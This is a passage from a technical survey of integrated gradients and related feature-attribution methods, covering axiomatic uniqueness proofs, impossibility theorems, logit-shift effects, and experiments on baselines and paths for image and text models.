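The uniqueness claim covers only methods that use a single path. The Shapley value, an older rule from game theory that many attribution tools use, averages over many paths and satisfies the same axioms. It switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

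The background section uses this rule to split the credit for min(x₁, x₂) equally, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). If x₁ switches first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ switches, so x₂ gets 1. If x₂ switches first, x₁ gets 1. The Shapley values are therefore ½ and ½. On the straight line, the inputs are α and 3α, so x₁ is always smaller. The slope is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂ throughout, so integrated gradients gives 1 and 0.

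Sundararajan and colleagues object to Shapley values on practical grounds. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so switching them from baseline to actual values one at a time, in just one order, takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients usually needs. They also suspect that the intermediate images, which mix actual and baseline pixels, are unlike anything in the training data and could produce misleading attributions.

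### Other paths that preserve symmetry

Even among single-path methods, integrated gradients is not unique. Symmetry preservation applies only when two variables have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas noticed that a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a simple example:

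γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Variables with the same distance to travel move together, so symmetric variables with equal values get equal attributions. Variables with different distances move at different rates. For F = x₁·x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, ½), this path gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, while integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each. Both methods satisfy all the axioms in the 2017 paper.

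A stronger symmetry axiom does not solve the problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried requiring that swapping two variables' values in both the input and the baseline also swaps their attributions. This rule still allows a method to use an indirect path for one particular pair of input and baseline, provided it uses the mirror-image path for the swapped pair.

Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and would keep straight lines unless there is a justification for another path. That is sensible, but because straight lines are simple, not because of the theorem. Some researchers have practical reasons for using another path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes one that adapts to the model, and argues that it also preserves symmetry.

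### The gap in the cost-sharing theorem

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a problem earlier in the argument, where the 2017 paper applies Friedman's theorem to neural networks. Friedman assumes that costs are smooth and never fall when demand rises, and that nobody's share of the cost is negative. But a network's output can fall when an input rises, and its attributions can be negative.

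This difference lets in methods that Friedman's assumptions exclude. Lundstrom and colleagues use F = x₁·x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), and a path that goes around three sides of a square:

- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), the output stays at 0 and neither variable gets anything.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets 1.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0 and gets −1.

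The attributions are 1 and −1, although the output and x₂ are both the same at the baseline and the input. The method still satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. No average of monotone paths could give this result, because every monotone path keeps x₂ at 0 and gives both variables zero attribution.

Whether this refutes the 2017 claim depends on what counts as a path method. The 2017 paper mentions monotone paths but leaves monotonicity out of its formal definition. If paths that double back are allowed, the claim might still be true, but Friedman's theorem does not prove it. Lundstrom and colleagues leave this question open.

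They repair the monotone version with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if the output never falls as any input moves from its baseline value towards its actual value, no input gets a negative attribution. For smooth functions, the only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are monotone path methods and their weighted averages.

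A smooth network's slopes are bounded between the baseline and the input, so we can add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum. By linearity, we can subtract the linear function's attributions, on which all the methods agree. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks, provided that the attributions exist and the paths do not run along creases, where the gradient is undefined.

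The new axiom seems reasonable for inputs, although it would exclude some methods for internal units, whose activations can rise and fall while the input moves in a straight line. Adding it also fixes two other uniqueness proofs from 2020 that used cost-sharing results in the same way. But it does not single out integrated gradients, since Shapley values satisfy it too.

### Four ways to single out integrated gradients

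Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four uniqueness theorems, each with a different set of assumptions.

| Distinctive assumption | Other assumptions | Methods considered |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation | Scale invariance | Methods that use one monotone path |
| Proportionality | Scale invariance, linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | All methods that use a baseline |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) | All methods that use a baseline |
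| Division of products by powers | Linearity, continuity | All methods that use a baseline, on analytic functions only |

**Symmetry preservation.** Scale invariance means that changing an input's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions if the model is adjusted to match. This closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If every variable differs between the baseline and the input, suitable units turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. In those units, the symmetry argument requires the path to be a straight line, and the path is still straight in the original units. *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method* makes a related argument about activations inside a network, based on consistency when the coordinates change. That argument starts from Friedman's theorem, so it also depends on the theorem holding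 for networks.

**Proportionality.** When the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each attribution must be proportional to the input's value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (3, 1), integrated gradients divides the output of 64 into 48 and 16, whereas the Shapley values are 45 and 19. Proportionality is a natural rule for investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural in machine learning.

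The **symmetric monotonicity** axiom compares inputs by the ratio of their attribution to their change from baseline. If F is at most as sensitive to xᵢ as G is to xⱼ everywhere between the baseline and the input, then the ratio for xᵢ in F cannot exceed the ratio for xⱼ in G. An input that equals its baseline value must get zero attribution.

For example, let F = x₁³ and G = 3x₁²x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The slope of F with respect to x₁ and the slope of G with respect to x₂ are both 3x₁², so x₁'s attribution in F must equal x₂'s attribution in G. F depends only on x₁, so x₁ gets all of F's change, which is 1. Therefore x₂ must get 1 of G's total change of 3, which leaves 2 for x₁. Integrated gradients gives this answer, but the Shapley values for G are 1.5 each. The proof repeats this step to find the attributions for every product of powers, and then approximates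 other smooth functions with polynomials. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the axiom using small finite changes.

**Division of products by powers.** This proof assumes that a product's output is divided among its inputs in proportion to their powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with a baseline of zero, x₁ must get 100/101 of the output and x₂ must get 1/101. The proof also assumes continuity, which means that the attributions for better and better Taylor approximations of a function approach those for the function itself. Since these approximations are sums of products of powers, the two assumptions together come close to stating the theorem's conclusion.

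Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this division fairer than the equal split that Shapley values give. But setting either input to zero would make the output zero, which is a reason to give them equal credit. The more specific axioms are supported mainly by intuitions about small examples like this one, and those intuitions conflict.

In the published version of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) doubt that a single best attribution method exists. They note that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property, and they recommend integrated gradients where its axioms suit the application. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

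### Axioms and causal effects

The axiomatic approach, which Sundararajan and colleagues say rules out artifacts of the attribution method, rules out only those that break the chosen axioms. An attribution can satisfy all the axioms and still poorly predict how changing the input would change the output. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, integrated gradients assigns zero to x₂, yet setting x₂ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Sensitivity (a) does not prevent this because it applies only when a single variable differs from the baseline.

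Implementation invariance also limits what attributions to inputs can reveal about a network's mechanism. The networks f and g from earlier have identical attributions, but they respond differently to changes inside them. At the input (3, 1), setting the output of the inner ReLU that receives x₁ to 2 lowers the output of f from 1 to 0. In g, the corresponding ReLU already outputs 2, so the network's output stays at 1.

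## Proofs of what attributions cannot show

An attribution method can satisfy the axioms without helping to predict what a model will do, and this problem extends beyond special cases such as min(x₁, x₂). In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that it affects every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Someone who sees only the attributions from such a method may be no better than chance at predicting how the output would respond to small changes in the actual input.

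### Two functions with the same attribution

Take a model with one input that can range from 0 to 1.5. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. Compare these two functions:

F(x) = x

G(x) = 3x up to x = ½, and 2 − x after that

F and G both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in each. For G, integrated gradients gets this value by averaging a slope of 3 over the first half of the path and a slope of −1 over the second half. But if x increases from 1 to 1.25, F rises to 1.25 and G falls to 0.75. The attribution of 1 therefore doesn't show whether increasing x will raise or lower the output.

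The attribution is also 1 for slopes other than −1. The function can do anything between ½ and 1.5, as long as it equals 1 at x = 1 and a straight line connects it to the baseline. If the function is flat after ½, this is the saturated case that integrated gradients was designed to handle. The method credits x for a change that happened earlier on the path, and for the same reason the slope at the end cannot be determined from its score.

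An attribution of zero also doesn't show how a function behaves near the input. A function that rises as 2x until x = ½ and then falls as 2 − 2x equals 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. With x = 0 as the baseline, its attribution at x = 1 is therefore 0, although its slope there is −2.

At x = 1, the plain gradient is 1 for F and −1 for G, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient passes this kind of test when the changes are small enough. The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they do not satisfy completeness.

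### The theorem

Completeness has its usual meaning here. The linearity condition concerns additive models, whose output is a sum of separate functions of each input, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). A linear method must give xⱼ the same attribution in the whole model as it would in fⱼ alone. (The linearity axiom from the previous section implies this when combined with sensitivity (b).) Together, the two conditions determine every attribution in an additive model:

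aⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ)

Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore agree on these models, and choosing between them does not help.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user must choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves when one input varies within some interval around its actual value. For example, one hypothesis could be that the output rises across the interval, and the other that it falls. The user chooses by applying any rule they like, including a randomized one, to the attributions.

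Two numbers measure how good the rule is. The true positive rate is the probability that it answers "rises" when the output does rise, and the true negative rate is the probability that it answers "falls" when the output does fall. Each is a worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Statisticians call these rates sensitivity and specificity, but sensitivity already has other meanings in this subject. The theorem is that

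true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate

A user can reach this limit without looking at the model, by flipping a biased coin. If the coin comes up "rises" 70% of the time, its true positive rate is 70% and its true negative rate is 30%. The natural rule, that a positive attribution means a rising output, is always right about F and always wrong about G.

The proof generalises the example. It assumes that the interval lies within the range of possible inputs and that the baseline lies outside the interval, leaving a gap between them.

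1. Choose one local behaviour that fits the first hypothesis and another that fits the second.
2. Extend each of them to the baseline, using the space in between to make the total change the same in both.
3. Add the same functions of the other inputs to both models. By the formula above, the two models now have identical attributions for every input.
4. Any rule that uses only the attributions must answer "rises" with the same probability, p, for both models. Its true positive rate is therefore at most p, and its true negative rate is at most 1 − p.

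The theorem also requires the model class to be rich enough to contain both functions. Bilodeau and colleagues call this a moderate requirement that neural networks easily satisfy. In the example, F(x) = ReLU(x) and G(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), so two ReLUs are enough. A class of only linear models would not be rich enough, because an attribution of 1 over a distance of 1 would imply a slope of 1.

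Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks. One is recourse, advising people how to change their inputs to get a better decision. Suppose G describes how a lender's score depends on the applicant's number of credit cards, suitably scaled. The attribution correctly credits the applicant's cards with raising the score, but getting another card would lower it. The other task is finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. The function that rises and returns to zero shows why an attribution of zero can't rule this out.

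The theorem affects only one of the three questions in the background section, sensitivity, when it is extended from tiny changes to changes across an interval. It doesn't affect division, since an attribution of 1 correctly accounts for the total change in both F and G. It also doesn't affect removal if removing an input means setting it to the attribution's baseline, because the theorem assumes that the baseline is outside the interval. In an additive model, the attribution exactly equals this removal effect. So the theorem gives no reason to expect gradients to estimate activation patching badly when both use the same replacement value. Separately, interactions between inputs can still make the two differ, as they do for min(x₁, x₂).

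### Replies to the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task precisely and then query the model directly. To find out how G changes when x rises from 1 to 1.25, we can run the model at both values and compare the results. This takes two forward passes. Integrated gradients takes far more computation and doesn't answer the question.

Answering broader questions takes more queries. To check that the output never falls anywhere in an interval, we would have to test many points, and we could still miss a narrow dip between them unless we knew a limit on how steep the function can be. Testing thousands of inputs or internal units, as in activation patching, also takes a lot of computation.

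A direct query also requires the user to have thought of the question. Sundararajan and colleagues would probably not have asked whether the name "charles" affected their question classifier if its attribution had not been surprisingly high. It is therefore reasonable to use attributions to find hypotheses and direct queries to test them. The theorem concerns what a user can conclude from attributions alone, so it does not rule out this use, but it does not guarantee that the hypotheses will be good.

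One objection is that trained networks may behave better than the theorem's worst cases. Training does not pick arbitrarily among the functions a network could represent, so functions like G might be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing their tests on trained networks, that structure acquired in training may help. They also prove an average-case result, but the average depends on which models we assume to be likely.

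If we knew that the output never reversed direction as an input increased, whatever the values of the other inputs, then a positive attribution from integrated gradients would rule out a local fall. We would have to learn this from the model's design or from tests, because the attribution is the same for F and G. An accurate model sometimes has to reverse direction. For example, a moderate dose of a drug can help a patient while a larger one does harm, and a medical model should reproduce this. How often such reversals mislead users is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

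In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) claim that the theorem does not apply to their method. The method learns an ordering of a model's internal components by training a mask that keeps some of them and replaces the rest with values from another prompt. The first of their two reasons is that the scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score changes their sum but not the ordering, so the change in output doesn't determine the sum. The method also leaves the score at zero when there is only one component, so if it were linear, every score in an additive model would be zero.

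This reason is correct but weak. Subtracting the average score from every integrated-gradients attribution would also break completeness, but two models with identical attributions would still have identical attributions afterward. Arora and colleagues show that after one step of ordinary gradient descent, their method's expected scores are proportional to integrated gradients with the average subtracted, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of components grows. The gradients at each point t on the path are weighted by 6t(1 − t). Half of this weight falls before t = ½ and half after, so a component whose effect follows G still gets the same score as one whose effect follows F, and only further training could separate them.

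Their second reason, which they consider much more substantive, is that the method directly optimises a task the user chooses, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In the main experiments, the task is to preserve the model's original behaviour after replacing all but the top-ranked components. This tests the effect of removing groups of components, so doing it well need not show whether a small increase in one component would raise or lower the output, which was the question in the example. The method therefore avoids the theorem mainly by addressing a different task, and experiments are needed to show how well it does that task.

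### Shifting the logits

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, identify a problem with the output that people choose to explain. Suppose a classifier has a logit fᵢ(x) for each class i. Add the same function g(x) to every logit:

f̃ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + g(x)

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit, and g can be any differentiable function.

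For example, take two classes with logits x₁ and 0. The probability of the first class depends only on x₁. Now add −x₁ + 5x₂ to both logits, which makes them 5x₂ and −x₁ + 5x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the results for the first class's logit are:

| Quantity | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 5 |
| Removal effects | 1 and 0 | 0 and 5 |
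| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | 0 and 5 |

The two models make identical predictions, but all the credit has moved from x₁ to an input that has no effect on those predictions. The shift therefore affects all three questions. Comparing the attributions with ablations of the same logit would not expose the problem, because the ablation results change in the same way. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent it either, because the two logits are different functions and the axiom allows their attributions to differ.

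The numbers in the table correctly describe the logit, but it is a mistake to treat them as an explanation of the prediction. The difference between two logits avoids this problem because g cancels out. In the example, the difference is x₁ in both models. Subtracting the average logit over all classes also works. The logit differences that researchers often use for language models therefore don't have this particular problem, but single logits do.

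*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The researchers altered the network so that its logits changed but its probabilities did not, then computed heatmaps at its last convolutional layer. Heatmaps based on the logits became strongly distorted and tended to look the same whatever the class, while those based on the probabilities did not change. In one picture, the logit heatmap highlighted the upper left corner, while the others highlighted lines drawn on grass. Because the researchers designed the alteration to cause the distortion, the experiment shows that it can happen in a full-sized network but not that ordinary training produces it.

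*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for explaining probabilities instead, on the grounds that gradients taken after the softmax best capture an input's effect on the classification. In its preliminary tests, using the logarithm of the probability mostly made no noticeable difference. But probabilities have the drawbacks described in the background section, including saturation near 0 and 1. Srinivas and Fleuret point out a related problem with the training loss, which is minus the log of the correct class's probability. When the network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so noise from training can easily dominate the gradient.

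They also show that a tiny change in the loss can greatly change its gradient. Adding ε·sin(mx) to the loss, with ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. For a function of one input, integrated gradients largely avoids this problem, because its exact attribution depends only on the function's values at the two ends of the path and can change by at most 0.002. The steep slopes could still distort a numerical estimate that uses too few steps. Integration does not protect against the logit shift, because g can change the logit by any amount.

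### Why logit gradients often look sensible

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that those of ordinary classifiers so often highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also encode what images of each class look like. The exponential of a logit can be read as an unnormalised joint probability of the image and class. On this reading, the logit's gradient shows how to make the image more typical of the class. The gradients would look sensible if this implicit model were close to the real distribution of images.

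To test the idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first version had an extra training objective that pulled the implicit model towards the real distribution, and the second had one that pushed it away. The third had a penalty on large gradients, which also improved the implicit model. They then used each network's gradients to find the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured the accuracy that remained. The first and third versions kept the most accuracy, and the second kept the least.

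Networks trained in these ways might tolerate missing pixels better, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the same ordinary network's inputs. Gradients from the first and third versions identified its dispensable pixels better than its own gradients did. This supports their hypothesis, but it also casts doubt on the test. If another network's gradients can score higher than the network's own, a map can do well by showing which parts of a photograph generally matter, without revealing much about the particular network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. If people must use them, they recommend training the network in one of the two ways that improved the gradients, although the versions they tested were about 72% and 77% accurate, compared with 78% for the ordinary network.

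## Experiments that vary the baseline and the path

Integrated gradients requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide which inputs get any attribution. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so an input that equals its baseline value gets zero, however much the network depends on it. With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a photograph of a black beetle, where the attributions miss the centre of the beetle and fall on the bright background.

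Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give a medical example. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but a baseline of zero gives that level no attribution. If the risk is ReLU(1 − x), where x is blood sugar and 1 is a healthy level, then the risk at x = 0 is 1. A baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 0, while a baseline of 1 gives (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. Both attributions are correct, but only the second is useful to a doctor, because it compares the patient with a healthy person rather than with someone whose blood sugar is also zero.

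Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone isn't enough. Tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope could give it a score of zero for "elephant", but if it were used as the baseline, the attributions might reflect the altered microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a black image or random noise acceptable, and note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. But images that look empty to a person may still contain signal for a network. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that an image classifier confidently predicted some class for most of the usual blank or scrambled images.

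### The Distill study

In a study published in the online journal Distill, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier with over 80% accuracy, and compared several ways to represent missing pixels.

| Baseline | How it represents absence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Every pixel is black | Black pixels get zero |
| Maximum distance | Each pixel takes the allowed value farthest from its own | It contains a lot of information about the original image |
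| Blurred | A blurred copy of the image | It favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | Every pixel is random | Some pixels match the image by chance |
| Gaussian noise | Random values centred on the image's own pixels | Some pixels match by chance, and the user must choose the amount of noise |
| Training data | An average over many training images | It needs more samples to converge |

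To test the baselines, the researchers took 1,000 correctly classified images and ranked each image's pixels by attribution. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with either an average value or blurred pixels, and measured how much of the original logit remained. A good ranking should make the logit fall quickly. Training data and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them.

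A second test replaced a box around the attributions' centre of mass. All the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than random attributions. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest this is because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs, where the centre of mass of random attributions also falls.

They do not name a best baseline. They gave every method 500 samples, although baselines that average over noise or training images need more samples than a single black image does, and their choices of blur width and noise level were somewhat arbitrary. The blurred baseline did well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a test can favour attributions whose baseline represents missing information the same way the test does.

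### The baseline inside the test

Picard and colleagues examined this problem in two popular tests. Deletion replaces an image's pixels in order of attribution and measures how fast the class score falls. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, restores the top-ranked pixels and measures how fast the score rises. For Deletion, they scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet50 classifier. The methods' ranking changed considerably depending on the replacement values.

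They proved that this happens even in linear models. Input times gradient and integrated gradients get the best possible score when the test sets inputs to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad get it when the test adds uniform random noise. In the investor's model from the background section, setting an investment to zero measures its contribution, and adding the same random amount to either one measures its slope. The two measures rank the investments in opposite orders, and neither ranking is wrong.

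Insertion gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of its score came from images unlike the network's training images. Picard and colleagues therefore think insertion mostly measures how the network responds to such images. Among the standard replacements they tried, those that removed more information also produced images less like the training images. They had more success with an image optimised to make the inputs to the network's last layer zero. This image has to be made separately for each network.

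### Averaging over baselines

Expected gradients avoids relying on one baseline by averaging integrated gradients over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

where E is the average over random training examples x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. Each sample uses a new baseline and needs only one gradient. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over the training examples, so completeness holds relative to that average. The method also keeps linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. It preserves symmetry if the training data treat the two inputs alike.

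Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients in 18 tests on synthetic data with correlated inputs. Expected gradients scored higher in 17, typically by about 2%, and they report a p-value of 0.00007. This matches the chance of getting at least 17 heads in 18 coin tosses, which treats the tests as independent. But the tests are variations on the same few measurements, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The tests also fill in missing inputs with averages, resampled values or imputed values, all based on the data. This may favour expected gradients, which also takes its baselines from the data.

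Averaging doesn't fully solve the original problem either. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, expected gradients gives wᵢ multiplied by the difference between xᵢ and its average, so an input with an average value gets zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues average over a black and a white baseline, and point out that a pixel's distances from the two always add up to 1, so every pixel has an equal chance of receiving credit. A mid-grey pixel can still get zero, because the two differences have opposite signs and cancel in a linear model. In a nonlinear network the slopes along the two paths differ, so the cancellation is usually only partial.

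*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises expected gradients for often giving too much credit to irrelevant background. A more specific set of baselines may help if the user has a clear comparison in mind. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a particle-physics study in which averaging over background events, recordings without the particle of interest, gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) weights the baselines unequally, using a score for how suitable each one is.

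### Guided and blurred paths

Changing the path can change the attributions even when the baseline stays the same. *Guided Integrated Gradients* starts from the observation that, along the straight-line path, an image classifier's output often stops changing early while the gradients remain large. In one example, the output changed very little after α = 0.3. These later gradients should mostly cancel, but for individual pixels they often don't, which leaves scattered attributions on irrelevant parts of the image.

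Guided IG tries to avoid the large gradients by moving different pixels at different times:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, find the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and add their contributions to their attributions.
4. Compute the gradient again and repeat until the image is complete.

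Each step depends on the previous one, so the steps for one image cannot run in parallel. The path can also stray far from the straight line. To limit this, the user can divide the line into segments and run the procedure on each, which forces the path to return to the line at points called anchors.

Guided IG keeps completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance. The paper leaves open whether it is additive, but a small example shows that it isn't. Suppose F = x₁·x₂ and G = 10·x₁, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). For F alone, the variables move together and get ½ each. For G alone, x₁ gets 10 and x₂ gets 0. For F + G, the slope with respect to x₁ is always larger, so x₂ moves first. This doesn't change the output, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets all 11. Linearity would require 10½ for x₁ and ½ for x₂. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still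 applies, because it requires only a weaker form of linearity, which Guided IG satisfies.

The researchers also tested Guided IG without human judgement. They computed attributions around loops of images that start and end at the same image, and argued that each pixel's total should be zero. Guided IG's mean squared error was about four to five times smaller than that of integrated gradients on three networks. But this test measures how consistent attributions are across baselines, not whether they describe the network correctly. Even exact integrated gradients fails it on x₁·x₂, where x₁'s total around a triangle is equal in size to the triangle's area.

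Blur IG, introduced by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, starts with a very blurred image and gradually sharpens it. If L(α) is the image at blur level α, the attribution to a pixel is

∫ [∂F/∂L] · [∂L/∂α] dα

from the highest level of blur to zero. The user doesn't choose a separate baseline, but the fully blurred image serves as one, and the attributions sum to the change in output from there. The user still has to decide how much blur is enough.

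Xu and colleagues argue that a path should only remove information from the image as it moves towards the baseline. Mixing an image with random noise can create shapes that were not there, and they think this caused some spurious highlights around a starfish. Gaussian blur never makes a light spot lighter or a dark spot darker, and under a few further conditions it is the only kind of blur with this property. Blur IG keeps the axioms that all path methods share but replaces symmetry preservation with these conditions on the path. They consider symmetry preservation less suitable for images because it ignores where pixels are.

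Blur IG can also show the level of detail at which a network recognises an object. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution came at blur widths between 6 and 3 pixels. For a Maltese dog, most came between 3 and 0, which suggests that the network relied on the dog's finer details. In a picture of a container that the network correctly classified as eggnog, only Blur IG highlighted the label, while integrated gradients and another method highlighted the top. The network classified similar containers without the label as water jugs, which supports Blur IG's attribution, although removing the label from the same photograph would have been a more direct test.

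### Smoothing and grouping pixels

SmoothGrad reduces noise in attributions by averaging them over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. It can be combined with any attribution method. Sturmfels and colleagues show that a version using input times gradient is close to expected gradients with a Gaussian baseline. The main differences are that this version multiplies the gradient by the noisy image instead of by the noise alone, and takes gradients only at the end of the path. With integrated gradients, SmoothGrad keeps linearity and implementation invariance, but the attributions sum to the average change in output for the noisy copies, not the change for the original image.

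XRAI scores regions instead of pixels. It segments the image in six ways, from fine to coarse, and adds up the integrated gradients in each segment. It then repeatedly selects the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area. Kapishnikov and colleagues motivate this with simulated two-pixel images that score 1 at one particular pair of values and below one half at the other sampled points. Changing either pixel would sharply lower the score, but integrated gradients sometimes assigns one of them zero attribution because of how the function behaves at points on the path far from the input. Summing over a region makes errors on single pixels matter less. XRAI remains implementation invariant, but it breaks sensitivity (b), since a pixel that never affects the output can share a region with pixels that do. Its scores per unit of area also do not sum to the change in output.

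*Guided Integrated Gradients* compares all these methods by AUC, which measures how well the attributions pick out the area that people marked as the object or lesion. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The results below use a black baseline where the method needs one. They cover 3,965 photographs from ImageNet, 5,000 from Open Images, and 165 of the retina.

| Method | ImageNet | Open Images | Retina |
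|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| XRAI with integrated gradients | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.793 |

Every variant scored higher than integrated gradients on ordinary photographs, but only Guided IG with anchors did so on retinal images. SmoothGrad and Guided IG without anchors scored lower there than even an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. The researchers suggest that smoothing is unsuitable for retinal images, where the attributions may need to be sparser.

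The best baseline also differed between datasets. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with black and white, and 0.689 with two random baselines. On retinal images the order was reversed, with scores of 0.833, 0.824 and 0.791. One possible reason is that retinal photographs usually have a black border, which correctly gets zero attribution with a black baseline.

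These scores measure agreement with people's markings, but a network may also use an object's surroundings. The edge detector beat integrated gradients on Open Images without any information about the network, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate account of what the network did.

### Baselines and paths for text

No ordinary word represents the absence of a word, so Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, which makes zero the natural limit. In their translation network, they set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers.

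This argument is less convincing for current transformers, many of which rescale each vector before the first layer, so that layer receives almost the same input whether an embedding has its full length or a tenth of it. Much of the change in the model's output along the path from a zero baseline may therefore happen very close to zero, where evenly spaced steps can miss it.

A special token can also serve as the baseline. Padding tokens fill out shorter texts to a common length, and models normally ignore them, so a model may have learned nothing useful about the padding embedding. A mask token stands for a hidden word that models such as BERT learn to predict. It represents an unknown word better, but most generative models do not have one.

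The user can also choose another real text as the baseline, which gives a narrower comparison. If the input is "The keys to the cabinet" and the baseline is "The key to the cabinet", every other word is the same in both texts and gets zero attribution. By completeness, "keys" gets the whole change in output. This validly measures the effect of the noun's number, but two forward passes give the same word-level result without integration.

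The points on a straight line between two embeddings usually match no word, whatever the baseline. Discretised integrated gradients replaces the line with a sequence of points close to the embeddings of real words. At each step it picks a nearby word and adjusts its embedding so that no coordinate reverses direction between baseline and input. Joining the points with straight lines and integrating accurately gives a path method, which satisfies the axioms that all path methods share. It may not preserve symmetry, because coordinates can move at different rates. Taking gradients only at the chosen points can also leave a larger gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the model's output. Each point is close to a real word, but the words at different positions may not form a sensible sentence.

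### Interactions between inputs

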